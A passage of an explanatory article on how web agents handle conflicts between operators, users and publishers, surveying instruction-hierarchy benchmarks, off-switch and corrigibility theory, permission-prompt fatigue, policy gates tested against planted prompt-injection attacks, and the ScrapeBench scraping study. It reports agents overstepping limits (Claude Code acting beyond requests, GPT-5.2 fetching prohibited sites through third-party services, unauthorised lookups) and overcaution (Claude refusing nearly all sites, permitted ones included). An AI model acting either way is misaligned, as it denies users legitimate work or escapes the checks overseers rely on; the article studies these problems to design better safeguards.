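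More reasoning helped. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the coding tasks with no reasoning and 60.9% with high effort. But trivial changes to the tags could alter the result. Zhang and colleagues used tags in which a larger number meant higher priority, then shifted the numbers slightly without changing their order. In five of the six models they tested this way, at least 8% of the tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. They ran these tests in early 2026, so newer models may do better.

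ManyIH-Bench gives the model every rank. On the web, an agent has to work out who is behind each source before it can rank it, and this is often the hardest part of the problem, even at a site like news.example with only a handful of sources.

### The effect of position

Laddha and colleagues wanted to know why models depart from the ranking. A system message differs from a web page in several ways at once: it comes first, it has a special role in the conversation, and its wording often identifies it as policy. Their benchmark, WhoWins, keeps each instruction's text the same and varies how it reaches the model.

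It has 1,080 scenarios, each with up to five conflicting instructions that no single reply can follow in full. In one scenario, the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each require a different way of capitalising field names. Laddha and colleagues collected 1,887,356 replies from 14 models with downloadable weights: five sizes of Qwen 3, seven of Qwen 3.5, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Software scored every reply. The percentages below exclude replies that followed none of the competing instructions.

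When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. That fell to 23% to 63% when the lines were in separate messages.

An operator's instruction normally comes first, in the system message, and everything the agent reads on the web arrives later. Laddha and colleagues measured how often the operator's line prevailed in that position:

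| Models | Operator's line wins against a later line |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6% to 17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 12% to 42% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76% |

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to follow this hierarchy, which probably explains much of the gap, although the model families differ in other ways. An agent running on a Qwen model could easily follow the last instruction it read, even if it conflicted with an operator's instruction to "Follow robots.txt" at the top of the conversation.

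The system role didn't reliably help either. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the operator's line less often when it was in the system message than when the same text was in a user message with a label. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The cause may be the tool descriptions, which the models' chat formats also place in or beside the system message.

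Moving the operator's line to the end raised its success rate by 20 to 48 points on Qwen 3 and by 12 to 20 points on gpt-oss. An operator could use this by repeating important rules after each page the agent reads. The operator would have to do this for every page, because an attacker's text also benefits from a late position.

Laddha and colleagues found that models did not always obey explicit ranks, even when there were only two. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-27B obeyed the stated ranks in 98.5% of the replies that followed one of the instructions. Counting replies that followed neither lowers this to 87.1%. No model reached 95% on this stricter measure.

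WhoWins covers only open-weight models and mostly one-line instructions, so its results may not carry over to the strongest commercial systems. OpenAI has measured how closely some of its models follow the whole Model Spec, including parts unrelated to conflicts. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

When a model followed one of two conflicting instructions, at most 2.92% of its replies pointed out the conflict or hedged. Laddha and colleagues searched for set phrases, so they may have missed some warnings, but the true share is probably still small. A user who asked for a summary of the phone review would most likely get one with no sign that the publisher had objected or that the agent had not followed an instruction from its operator.

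## When to ask a human, and which human

When an agent can't settle a conflict by ranking its sources, it can stop and ask a human who can answer. Engineers call this escalation. Models rarely point out conflicts on their own, so the operator may need software that pauses the agent when two signals conflict. But every question interrupts somebody, and people who get a lot of them start approving without reading. The operator therefore has to decide which conflicts the agent should ask about and whom it should ask.

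### What an answer is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine gains by letting a human overrule it. A robot is considering an act worth U to a human. The robot doesn't know U, only how likely each value is. It can act at once, do nothing (worth 0), or propose the act and wait for the human to approve or reject it. The paper is mainly about whether a robot would let people switch it off, but the same calculation applies to an agent deciding whether to ask permission.

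Write E for the average over everything U might be, and c for the cost of the interruption, which the original game leaves out:

```
best without asking    max(E[U], 0)      act only if the average is positive
asking                 E[max(U, 0)]      the human approves only if U is positive
value of asking        E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) − c
```

Apart from the burden of asking, consulting a human who judges correctly can never make things worse. The human allows the act if its value U is positive and blocks it otherwise, so the result is worth max(U, 0). This is never less than U or 0, so on average asking is at least as good as acting without asking or not acting at all. If the act could turn out either good or bad, asking is strictly better.

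Suppose an act has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of costing 20:

```
acting alone           0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20    =  1
asking                 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0     =  7
value of asking        7 − 1 − c              =  6 − c
```

The agent should ask unless the burden of interrupting the human is greater than 6. If it were 99% sure that the act was good, acting alone would be worth 9.7 and asking 9.9, so the burden of almost any interruption would outweigh the gain of 0.2.

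Asking a human only helps if the answer depends on whether the act is good. If the human approves 93% of requests regardless of merit, an agent that asks gets, on average, 93% of the value it would have got by acting alone, so asking is a mistake even when it takes no time or effort.

Careless approval does more damage when the agent would otherwise not have acted. If the chance of a good result is only 50%, acting is worth −5 on average, so an agent with nobody to ask should do nothing. If it asks the person who approves 93% of requests, the average is −4.65. Agents tend to ask when they doubt an action, so this case may be common.

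### Objections to the argument

The game has one human, who knows whether the act is good and tells the agent. It lasts one round, asking carries no penalty, and the agent has no other way to find out. Critics have dropped most of these assumptions one by one.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The assistant thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are wrong, because she misspeaks or deceives herself, the assistant does better by not asking. Neth also points out that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn more, since new evidence can mislead it.

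His hotel example depends on the assistant having to obey the answer. An assistant that could decide for itself would never do worse for hearing Alice's answer, but it might ignore her refusal. For a web agent, that would defeat the purpose of asking. The example is therefore a better argument for not asking about acts that are almost certainly fine than for overriding people who say no.

The human may also lack information that the agent has. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows which of two versions of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version its deletion code was written for. The value of running the code is:

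| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | 3 | −5 (crash) |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the assistant always asks but can't say which code it has, the user's best policy is to approve only on version 2, which gives an average result of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs the version 1 code without asking and asks only about the version 2 code, which could crash the computer. Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. To get a useful answer, an agent should therefore include what it has read, such as the clause in the terms, and not just ask "May I fetch this page?"

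Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, add the cost of answering. They imagine a household robot that asks for approval before it picks up each mug or rinses each plate. It would never do anything its owner disliked, but nobody would want it. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models to which the off-switch game belongs.)

The most important objection for safety is that the agent's own estimates may be wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that an agent should accept correction even if its programmers have made errors. In the worked example, suppose the true chance of a good result is 70% but the agent believes it is 99%. It will calculate that asking gains 0.2, when the real gain is 6, so it won't ask. *New paper*, a summary from MIRI, the research institute that published Carey's work, suggests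 relying on something smaller, such as one verified module, instead of on all the agent's beliefs being right. A web agent's operator could do this with a fixed rule that some acts, such as payments, always need approval, however confident the model is.

The web also breaks the assumption that only one human is involved. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a second human only as a complication for later work, but the phone case has at least four parties. When the user approves an act, the agent learns that the act is good for the user but almost nothing about whether the publisher objects.

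### How people answer permission prompts

The 93% in the example is a real approval rate from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It is how often users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted its requests to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, gives a newer figure of 97%.

Most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test how carefully people review requests, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50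 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier, which reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Even so, the decline within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

People outside software can do better, at least for a short time. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from other industries to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action accepted 94% of the actions the task required and 40% of the others. Some approvals in the second group may not have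 been mistakes, since nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome.

These results can go into the worked example. If a person approves a share *g* of good acts and a share *b* of bad ones, asking is worth 7*g* − 6*b*, before the cost of the interruption:

| Who answers | Good acts approved | Bad acts approved | Value |
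|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 100% | 0% | 7 |
| Yan's participants | 94% | 40% | 4.2 |
| Anthropic's testers | 100% (assumed) | 86% | 1.8 |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts | 100% (assumed) | 95% | 1.3 |
| Nobody (the agent acts alone) | | | 1 |
| Someone who approves 97% whatever the merit | 97% | 97% | 0.97 |
| Someone who approves 93% whatever the merit | 93% | 93% | 0.93 |

The rows come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that real people are worth asking a few times a day but hardly worth asking fifty times in a session.

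People's own accounts are consistent with this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, and the real share is probably higher.

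Another problem besides fatigue is that many prompts don't contain what a person needs to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show the user what the script does.

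People who switch on automatic approval may still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work as a whole.

Prompts about a website's rules pose another difficulty, because users may judge requests by other criteria. Respondents to a survey by Salerno and colleagues judged requests mainly by the risk to their own systems and data and by whether the request fitted the task. Almost all (98.1%) said they were more willing to grant read-only access. Fetching the phone review is read-only and fits the task, so most users would approve it at a glance, even though the publisher's terms prohibit fetching it.

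### When models ask

A model left to decide when to ask may do so too seldom or too often. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models given an incomplete question often picked one interpretation and answered confidently. Models instructed to ask for clarification either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The researchers had more success when they trained a model, rewarding each question according to how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer, and separately rewarding the model for asking only when the query was ambiguous.

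This is close to the value-of-asking formula. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent that asks only if it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and so improve its next action.

Models also differ in how readily they ask. *LHAW* (2026) is a benchmark of long tasks from which the researchers removed necessary details. It measures how many questions each agent asks and how much each question improves the result, and it varies how burdensome the agent believes questions to be. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 285 such tasks and that models showed widely different strategies on them. An operator who swaps one model for another may therefore get many more or far fewer questions without changing any instructions.

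These tests involve missing task details that the user can supply. When an agent faces a conflict between a publisher and a user, however, the user may not know the answer.

### Who can answer which question

*Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, proposes two tests for a clarifying question. The answer must be likely to help with the task, and the person must be able to give it. Users could describe what they had seen a program do, for instance, but not its internal state. For questions about permissions, the person must also have the authority to decide the matter.

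| Question in the phone case | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the report need the reviewer's wording, or only the facts? | user |
| Does "Follow robots.txt" include the `ai-use=n` line? | operator |
| Does the subscription agreement allow automated access? | operator, by checking the agreement |
| Is the header on the phone review an exception to robots.txt? | publisher |
| Will the publisher waive its terms for this company? | publisher |
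| May the company reproduce the review in a report it sells? | whoever owns the copyright |

Some of these questions are about facts, such as what a contract contains. Anyone with access to the facts can answer them, including a user who has a copy of the contract. The others require a decision, and only the person with the power to make it can answer.

An agent should record each approval with the approver's name and the question they answered, so that nobody later mistakes a user's approval for the publisher's.

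Some people also answer faster than others. The user is probably at the keyboard, a colleague may take an hour to find a contract, and a publisher may take days to answer an email or never reply. It makes sense to ask the user or a colleague first, if they can answer the question.

### Designs that need fewer questions

The simplest way to ask fewer questions is to reuse each answer. If an interruption reduces the gain by 2 and settles one fetch, the gain of 6 in the worked example falls to 4. If the same answer settles ten similar fetches, the reduction is only 0.2 per fetch. It makes sense to ask once per site whether the publisher has consented to automated access, since the answer probably won't change between reviews.

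Coding agents already offer approvals of different lengths. *Permissions Reference*, the documentation of one small project, lets a user approve an action once, for the current session, or for all later sessions in the same workspace. Users can also list web addresses that the agent may fetch without asking. Amp's *How We Think About Permissions*, from the makers of another coding agent, combines a general rule with a narrow exception. The agent must ask before it creates an entry in the task tracker Jira, unless the entry belongs to a project called EXPERIMENT. The company in the phone case could write a similar pair:

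```
ask      before fetching from any site whose terms prohibit automated access
allow    news.example/reviews/, up to 20 pages a day, until the agreement ends
```

The limits matter because people often write standing permissions that are far too broad. Anthropic reports that many users have rules that let Claude Code run any Python program, which lets it do almost anything. Claude Code's automatic mode ignores those rules.

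Standing rules also reduce prompts less than their designers hope. Some of Yan's participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The number of prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but these participants blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% among those asked to approve every action. They approved two thirds of the excessive actions that reached them as prompts. Fatigue is an unlikely reason, since they had fewer prompts to answer. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment ended, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but there is no sign that the rules made people safer.

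Another approach is to predict the answer from earlier ones. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a user study of what influences people's decisions, intended to support such predictions. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may come from fatigue, so a system that learns from them could turn inattention into policy. Software can also apply a real approval too broadly. In tests on 52 actions in which Claude Code had overstepped, Anthropic's classifier missed 17%. In those cases, it usually identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, one user asked for a proposed code change to be cleaned up but did not mention overwriting the project's history.

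Anthropic's data also suggest that agents should ask about plans instead of individual steps. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented but only 3% of its individual requests. Plans may give people more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't prove that users read plans more carefully. But a plan that includes "fetch three reviews from a site whose terms prohibit it" at least lets someone see the conflict before the work begins.

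Websites can require a question too. In the agent-permissions.json format, a site owner does this with a flag called `human_in_the_loop`. One of the examples from Marro and colleagues is:

```
{
  "verb": "follow_link",
  "selector": "*",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
}
```

The asterisk covers every link on the page, so an agent following ten links would need ten confirmations. By the tenth, the user would probably be clicking without looking. The flag is more useful on a single consequential step. In an example from the Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group's project page for the format, *agent-permissions.json*, a human must confirm before the agent enters an email address in a checkout form.

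According to the project page, the flag "requires explicit human confirmation". It doesn't specify which human, but in practice it will be the user, who is the only person present. That suits a purchase, because the user pays for it. The user's confirmation wouldn't help with the terms at news.example, where the publisher's consent is missing. The format also gives the site no way to check that anyone confirmed.

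### Asking compared with a fixed ranking

An operator could avoid questions altogether by giving the agent a fixed priority ordering and a default for whatever the ordering leaves open.

Applying the ordering is much faster than asking a human, and it works when nobody is available. Claude Code normally asks the user after its classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. When it runs unattended, it ends the process instead. An agent that collects reviews overnight would either stop at the first unresolved conflict or need a rule to resolve it.

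An ordering is also more predictable. Users and publishers can read it in advance, and it produces the same answer at the fiftieth conflict as at the first, which Anthropic's testers did not. But someone or something still has to decide which rule applies to each case, and those decisions can be inconsistent. When Yan had a language model classify ten difficult software tools by what they could do, ten times each, it gave five of them different labels on different runs.

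Accountability is less clear-cut. An approval attaches a person's name to a decision, which is valuable if the person understood it. If they were clicking through dozens of prompts, the name mostly helps investigators assign blame. With a fixed ordering, the operator who chose it is responsible and had time to think about the choice.

A fixed ordering repeats its mistakes on every site, although this makes them easier to find and correct. It can't reveal that a contract exists or that a publisher has changed its mind. A human can supply such facts but may be a worse judge than the machine. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people make mistakes, a robot that works out what they want can do better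 than one that follows their literal orders. The paper still suggests leaning towards obedience, partly because the robot's model of the person may be wrong.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes an agent with five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and completing the assigned task. Because the task comes last, no reward for finishing it can outweigh an instruction to stop.

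That ordering doesn't settle which human to defer to when the user and the publisher disagree. A web agent needs its fixed rules to establish who has the final say over each kind of act. It can then ask only when a fact or decision is missing, a particular person can supply it, and the answer would change what the agent does. When a conflict comes up often and a wrong choice would do little harm, following a published default is better than asking someone.

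### The question to ask at news.example

The agent shouldn't ask the user whether to ignore the terms. The user has already said yes, so asking would interrupt them without telling the agent anything new.

The missing fact is what the subscription agreement contains, and the person to ask is whoever manages the agent for the company, since that person can get the agreement and can also explain the instruction to follow robots.txt. The message could be:

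> A colleague has asked our agent to fetch news.example/reviews/phone and summarise it for a report we plan to sell. The site's terms prohibit automated access without the publisher's written consent. Does our subscription agreement give that consent, and does it allow us to put articles into an AI model? If so, please send the clause and any limits. The site's robots.txt also has a line against AI use. If the agreement allows this use, may the agent go ahead despite your instruction to follow robots.txt? The agent will not fetch the page until you reply.

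In the message, the agent gives the manager the facts she needs and explains what happens if nobody answers. The agent also asks for the clause, because a bare "yes" could be another careless approval.

| Reply | What the agent does next |
|---|---|
| The agreement allows both, and the manager agrees | fetches the review, reports the facts in its own words, and saves the answer for other pages the clause covers |
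| The agreement allows automated access but doesn't mention AI | asks the publisher whether the review's `ai-use=y` header is an exception to robots.txt, and leaves the review out of the model until it hears back |
| There is no such clause, or no reply | leaves the page alone and tells the user why |

If the user says that the report needs the reviewer's wording, the agent also has a question for whoever owns the copyright.

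For a single review, it may be quicker for the user to open the page in an ordinary browser and paste the text into the task. That isn't automated access, and `ai-use` doesn't cover pasted text, though the licence still applies. If the company expects to use news.example again, asking the manager is worthwhile.

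## Enforcing the decision and testing the agent

Suppose the manager replies that the subscription agreement does not cover automated access. The agent should not access the phone review, but the user may repeat the request, or the model may stop acting on the reply halfway through a long task. The operator needs ways to enforce the decision and to measure how often the agent gets such decisions right.

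### Inside the model or outside it

The operator can put the rules in the model's prompt and rely on the model to follow them. Or it can run a separate program, called a gate, that receives each action the model proposes and carries it out only if the rules allow it.

A model can interpret vague language, for example by working out that "automated means" includes an AI agent, and it can do this on a new site without any preparation. But it may read the same clause differently on different occasions. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) calls this "security reasoning drift", a term from A2AS, an industry framework that puts policies in the prompt. A gate gives the same answer every time, and text on a hostile page can't override its rules. But it can apply only the rules that someone has written for it, and only to the facts it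 has.

A second model that reviews each action is a compromise. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compared such a reviewer with a gate on simulated airline customer service. Task success did not differ significantly, but the reviewer made each simulation 74% longer on average. With a small local model as the reviewer, the agent succeeded in all five attempts on only 16% of tasks, compared with 32% under the gate.

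### What a gate can check

AgenticRei, the gate that Joshi and colleagues built, intercepts every tool call and every message to another agent. It reduces each one to a subject, an action and a resource, such as "this agent, fetch, the phone review". A policy engine then returns "permit", "prohibit" or "default deny". "Default deny" covers errors, timeouts and anything no rule mentions.

AgenticRei's policies can also attach duties to permissions. In one example, an agent may install software on a company's machines but must then notify the head of information security. The gate records the duty with a deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it. A dispensation waives a duty, as when a bank's payments agent must report large transactions to a US financial-crime authority unless the other party is exempt. A policy can also rank one named rule above another, as the superiority relation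 does in defeasible logic. In the bank's policy, a permission that requires approval overrides the ban on large automatic payments, and the policy names the authority that must approve.

Web agents could use all of these. The CC BY-NC licence on the phone review permits copying but imposes a duty to credit the author, which the reviewer could waive. Naming who has the authority to consent would help with the user's claim that "we subscribe". A gate that accepted any statement of consent would allow the fetch, while one that accepted consent only from the manager of the company's subscriptions would hold the fetch until that manager consented.

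Joshi and colleagues have demonstrated AgenticRei only on worked examples, where each decision took less than 10 milliseconds. Their prototype simulates the credential check, and they have not measured how an agent performs under AgenticRei.

FORGE, from Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, also tracks what influenced each action. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with a link wherever one event may depend on another. Its policies are in Datalog, a language of if-then rules that computer scientists first developed for databases. This rule stops an agent from sending secrets to an outsider after it has read something untrustworthy:

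```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The rule denies the action if all three conditions on the right hold. Other rules pass the labels `Tainted` and `HasSecret` along the graph, so an email inherits them from every document that may have influenced it. FORGE combines its rules by deny-overrides, and the operator chooses the default.

An operator could label the phone review "non-commercial" in the same way and block any paid report that depends on it, but this would block too much. FORGE treats everything a model writes as dependent on every message the model was given, so the rule would also block a report that took only the phone's battery life from the review. The graph shows that the agent read the review before it wrote the report, but not whether it copied anything.

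A gate also has to cover every route to the outside world. In ScrapeBench, the benchmark by Imperial and colleagues, GPT-5.2 fetched the content of 409 sites through third-party services that read pages on a visitor's behalf. A gate that only compared the requested address with a list of closed sites would have let those fetches through.

A gate that checks only the request can't enforce the `ai-use` header, because the header arrives with the page. Most agents pass a fetched page straight to the model, so the gate has to hold the response, read the header and release the text only if the rules allow AI use.

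### What the gates achieved in tests

Palumbo and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both used τ²-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline and a shop, each with a written policy. They also both used AgentDojo, in which an attacker plants instructions in the material an agent reads. They tested different models and attacks, so the results for the two gates are not directly comparable.

| Gate and test | Measure | Without the gate | With the gate |
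|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, airline | tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| FORGE, shop | tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| FORGE, AgentDojo | attacks that succeeded | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, AgentDojo | ordinary tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS, airline | changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| NOMOS, airline | tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| NOMOS, shop | changes that broke the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
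| NOMOS, shop | tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| NOMOS, AgentDojo banking | attacks that succeeded | 46.5% | 0.0% |
| NOMOS, AgentDojo banking | ordinary tasks completed | 79.2% | 70.8% |

Blocking an agent's forbidden actions can help it complete a task. In the airline tasks, a forbidden cancellation leaves the records in the wrong state, so the benchmark counts the task as failed. Both gates return an explanation with each refusal, and the agent can try something else. With FORGE, the share of airline tasks that GPT-5.2 completed in all four attempts rose from 34% to 62%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's share fell from 76% to 68%.

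FORGE also prevented unauthorised lookups in a system of five agents that may look up drug labels in a US government database only after a supervisor agent approves. Without the gate, the agents made 40 unauthorised lookups in 15 trials. With it, they made none and still answered every question correctly.

Gates interfere most with legitimate tasks that require the agent to act on something it has read. NOMOS blocked a bill payment because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill, which is also where an attacker would put one. On AgentDojo's other suites, such rules lowered completion of ordinary tasks by up to 76 percentage points. Under a stricter FORGE policy, which blocked consequential actions once the agent had seen untrusted content, the agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks. Web agents spend most of their time acting on what they have just read, so operators should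 reserve such rules for payments and other actions that are hard to undo.

### What prose loses on the way to rules

NOMOS starts from a policy in ordinary English. A language model proposes rules, and a conventional program checks them against the list of tools and discards or repairs the faulty ones. Each remaining rule blocks a tool either while a condition holds or until it holds. If the fact needed to check the condition is missing, the first kind of rule allows the action and the second kind blocks it.

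Of the rules that the model proposed, 37% of the 79 for the airline and 13% of the 53 for the shop could not have worked as written. One clause in the shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate a customer before doing anything else. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool, including the only two that could authenticate anyone, until the customer was authenticated. In a separate run without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not have worked.

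Mistakes about meaning are harder to catch. A telecom company's policy tells staff to check that a bill is overdue before they request payment. The model produced the opposite rule, which forbids requesting payment while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

Another mistake remained in the compiled rules. The airline does not let passengers change basic economy flights, but it does let them move to a better cabin on the same flights. The compiled rule blocked both, and so did the reference rule that Yu and colleagues had written by hand. The reference set agreed with all 228 of the compiled rules' refusals on this test, but that comparison could not reveal a misreading that both sets shared.

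Exceptions and permissions seem especially easy to lose. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) translated a university's policies into machine-checkable constraints. Its main method failed on 20.8% of 443 rules, mostly because of long compound sentences and embedded lists. The method recorded exceptions, such as a registrar's power to waive a prerequisite, only as notes that one rule overrides another, and left a later program to apply them.

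On lease contracts, the pipeline's accuracy in distinguishing obligations, permissions and prohibitions fell from 0.81 to 0.37, and its score for permissions was 0.038 out of 1. Leases often grant a right with the words "shall be entitled", and the pipeline treats "shall" as marking an obligation. Kaewsawee and colleagues expect a new vocabulary file to fix this. Until someone writes one, the pipeline could classify a company's right to automated access as a duty to crawl the site if the subscription agreement grants that right with "shall be entitled".

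Translation can also settle a disputed question without anyone noticing. The clause against automated access at news.example might become:

```
Deny(a) :- AutomatedFetch(a, "news.example"), not WrittenConsent("news.example").
WrittenConsent(s) :- AgreementAllowsAutomation(s).
```

If a programmer adds the line `WrittenConsent(s) :- RobotsAllows(s)`, the agent will treat an Allow line in robots.txt as the publisher's written consent. Contract law has not settled whether an Allow line is written consent, and someone reading the code would not see that anyone had to decide this.

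Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking any translated policy to confirm that every requirement in the text has at least one rule and that the text supports every rule. Someone can do both checks on an airline's policy before deploying an agent. A web agent meets new terms on almost every site, so nobody will review each new translation. It would be more practical for the operator to write a few general rules in advance, such as "do not fetch from a site that prohibits it unless consent is on record". The model would then only have to label each site.

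### What a log must record

A reviewer examining a past decision needs to know whether the gate applied its rules correctly and whether it had the right facts. AgenticRei's log covers the first point fairly well by recording, for each decision, the rule that matched, the issuers of any credentials and a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the policy in force. FORGE can return a trace showing why it denied an action.

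The facts are harder to reconstruct because AgenticRei logs the names of attributes but not their values. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that replaying a decision fully would also require the data behind the request. The log is append-only, but it has no mechanism for detecting tampering.

A web agent's log also has to keep the signals themselves, because a site owner can change robots.txt or the terms the next day. In one ScrapeBench run, the link to Microsoft's terms led to a page about recycling. A log that contained only "terms checked" would have hidden that. For the phone review, an adequate entry might be:

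```
{
  "action": "fetch news.example/reviews/phone",
  "decision": "deny",
  "rule": "no automated fetch without consent",
  "policy_version": "2026-12-01",
  "signals": [
    { "source": "robots.txt", "loaded": true, "copy": "file-0412",
      "reading": "allow" },
    { "source": "terms of service", "loaded": true, "copy": "file-0413",
      "reading": "disallow without written consent" }
  ],
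  "claims": [ { "from": "user", "text": "we subscribe", "checked": true } ],
  "answer": { "from": "agent manager",
              "text": "agreement does not cover automated access" }
}
```

Each log entry keeps the original texts separate from the agent's interpretation of them, so a reviewer can spot a misreading. The log should include both the actions the gate allowed and those it blocked, so that reviewers can look for violations among the allowed actions and needless refusals among the blocked ones.

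### ScrapeBench: six agents on 1,895 websites

ScrapeBench, which Imperial and colleagues published in November 2026, measures both kinds of mistake. They gave six agents a tool for fetching pages, limited to five fetches per site, and asked them to scrape the landing page of each of 1,895 popular websites. Of these, 1,626 prohibited scraping in their terms or robots.txt and 269 did not. Fetching no content counted as compliance if the site prohibited scraping and as over-refusal if it did not. Robots.txt and the terms themselves didn't count as content.

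All eight prompts began with the same request. The first added nothing, and the second mentioned that most sites have policies on scraping. The third included an instruction to comply with them. The fourth supplied links to the policies, the fifth supplied their text, and the sixth supplied the text with an instruction to comply. The seventh combined links and text with a warning that a breach might be illegal. The eighth included an instruction to ignore the policies.

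| Compliance on prohibited sites | Neutral | Links | Text, links and legal warning | "Ignore the policies" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0 | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | near 0 | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | near 0 | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | near 0 | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | near 0 | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
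| Human participants | 48.9% | 57.3% | 65.1% | not tested |

Including the policy text in the prompt made the largest difference. With the policies included but no instruction to obey them, Claude complied on 83.6% of prohibited sites, Gemini on 75.2% and GPT-5.2 on 73.9%, while Qwen stayed at 2.9%. Compared with the prompt that only told the models to comply, including the policies also reduced over-refusals on sites with no prohibition, from 16.4% to 8.2% for Claude and from 12.6% to 1.5% for Gemini.

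Users rarely paste in a site's terms, but the software around the model could add them to the prompt. Most of the agents stopped checking the live policies once a version was in the prompt, so if a user pasted in false terms, the agent would probably not detect it. The software would therefore have to fetch the text itself.

When told to ignore the policies, Claude refused almost everything, including 98.5% of the sites with no prohibition. Imperial and colleagues read its replies and found that it refused regardless of what the site's policies contained. The user in the phone case gives much the same instruction, "ignore the terms, because we subscribe". Refusing there would be almost as unhelpful as obeying, since the claim about the subscription is worth checking. Claude, Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Kimi complied with the terms more when told to ignore them than when the prompt didn't mention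 them, perhaps because the instruction indicated that terms exist.

Imperial and colleagues recruited the 180 human participants, all US residents, online. Each saw 15 sites and chose whether to press a "scrape" button, which only displayed a saved copy of the page. People were far more cautious than the agents under the neutral prompt, but they also declined 38.9% of the sites with no prohibition. That rose to 42.8% with links and 45.8% with the legal warning, an increase that could be due to chance. They opened the terms less often than the agents did. They complied on 67.1% of the prohibited sites when they opened the terms and 55.7% when they didn't.

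### Why agents that read the terms still broke them

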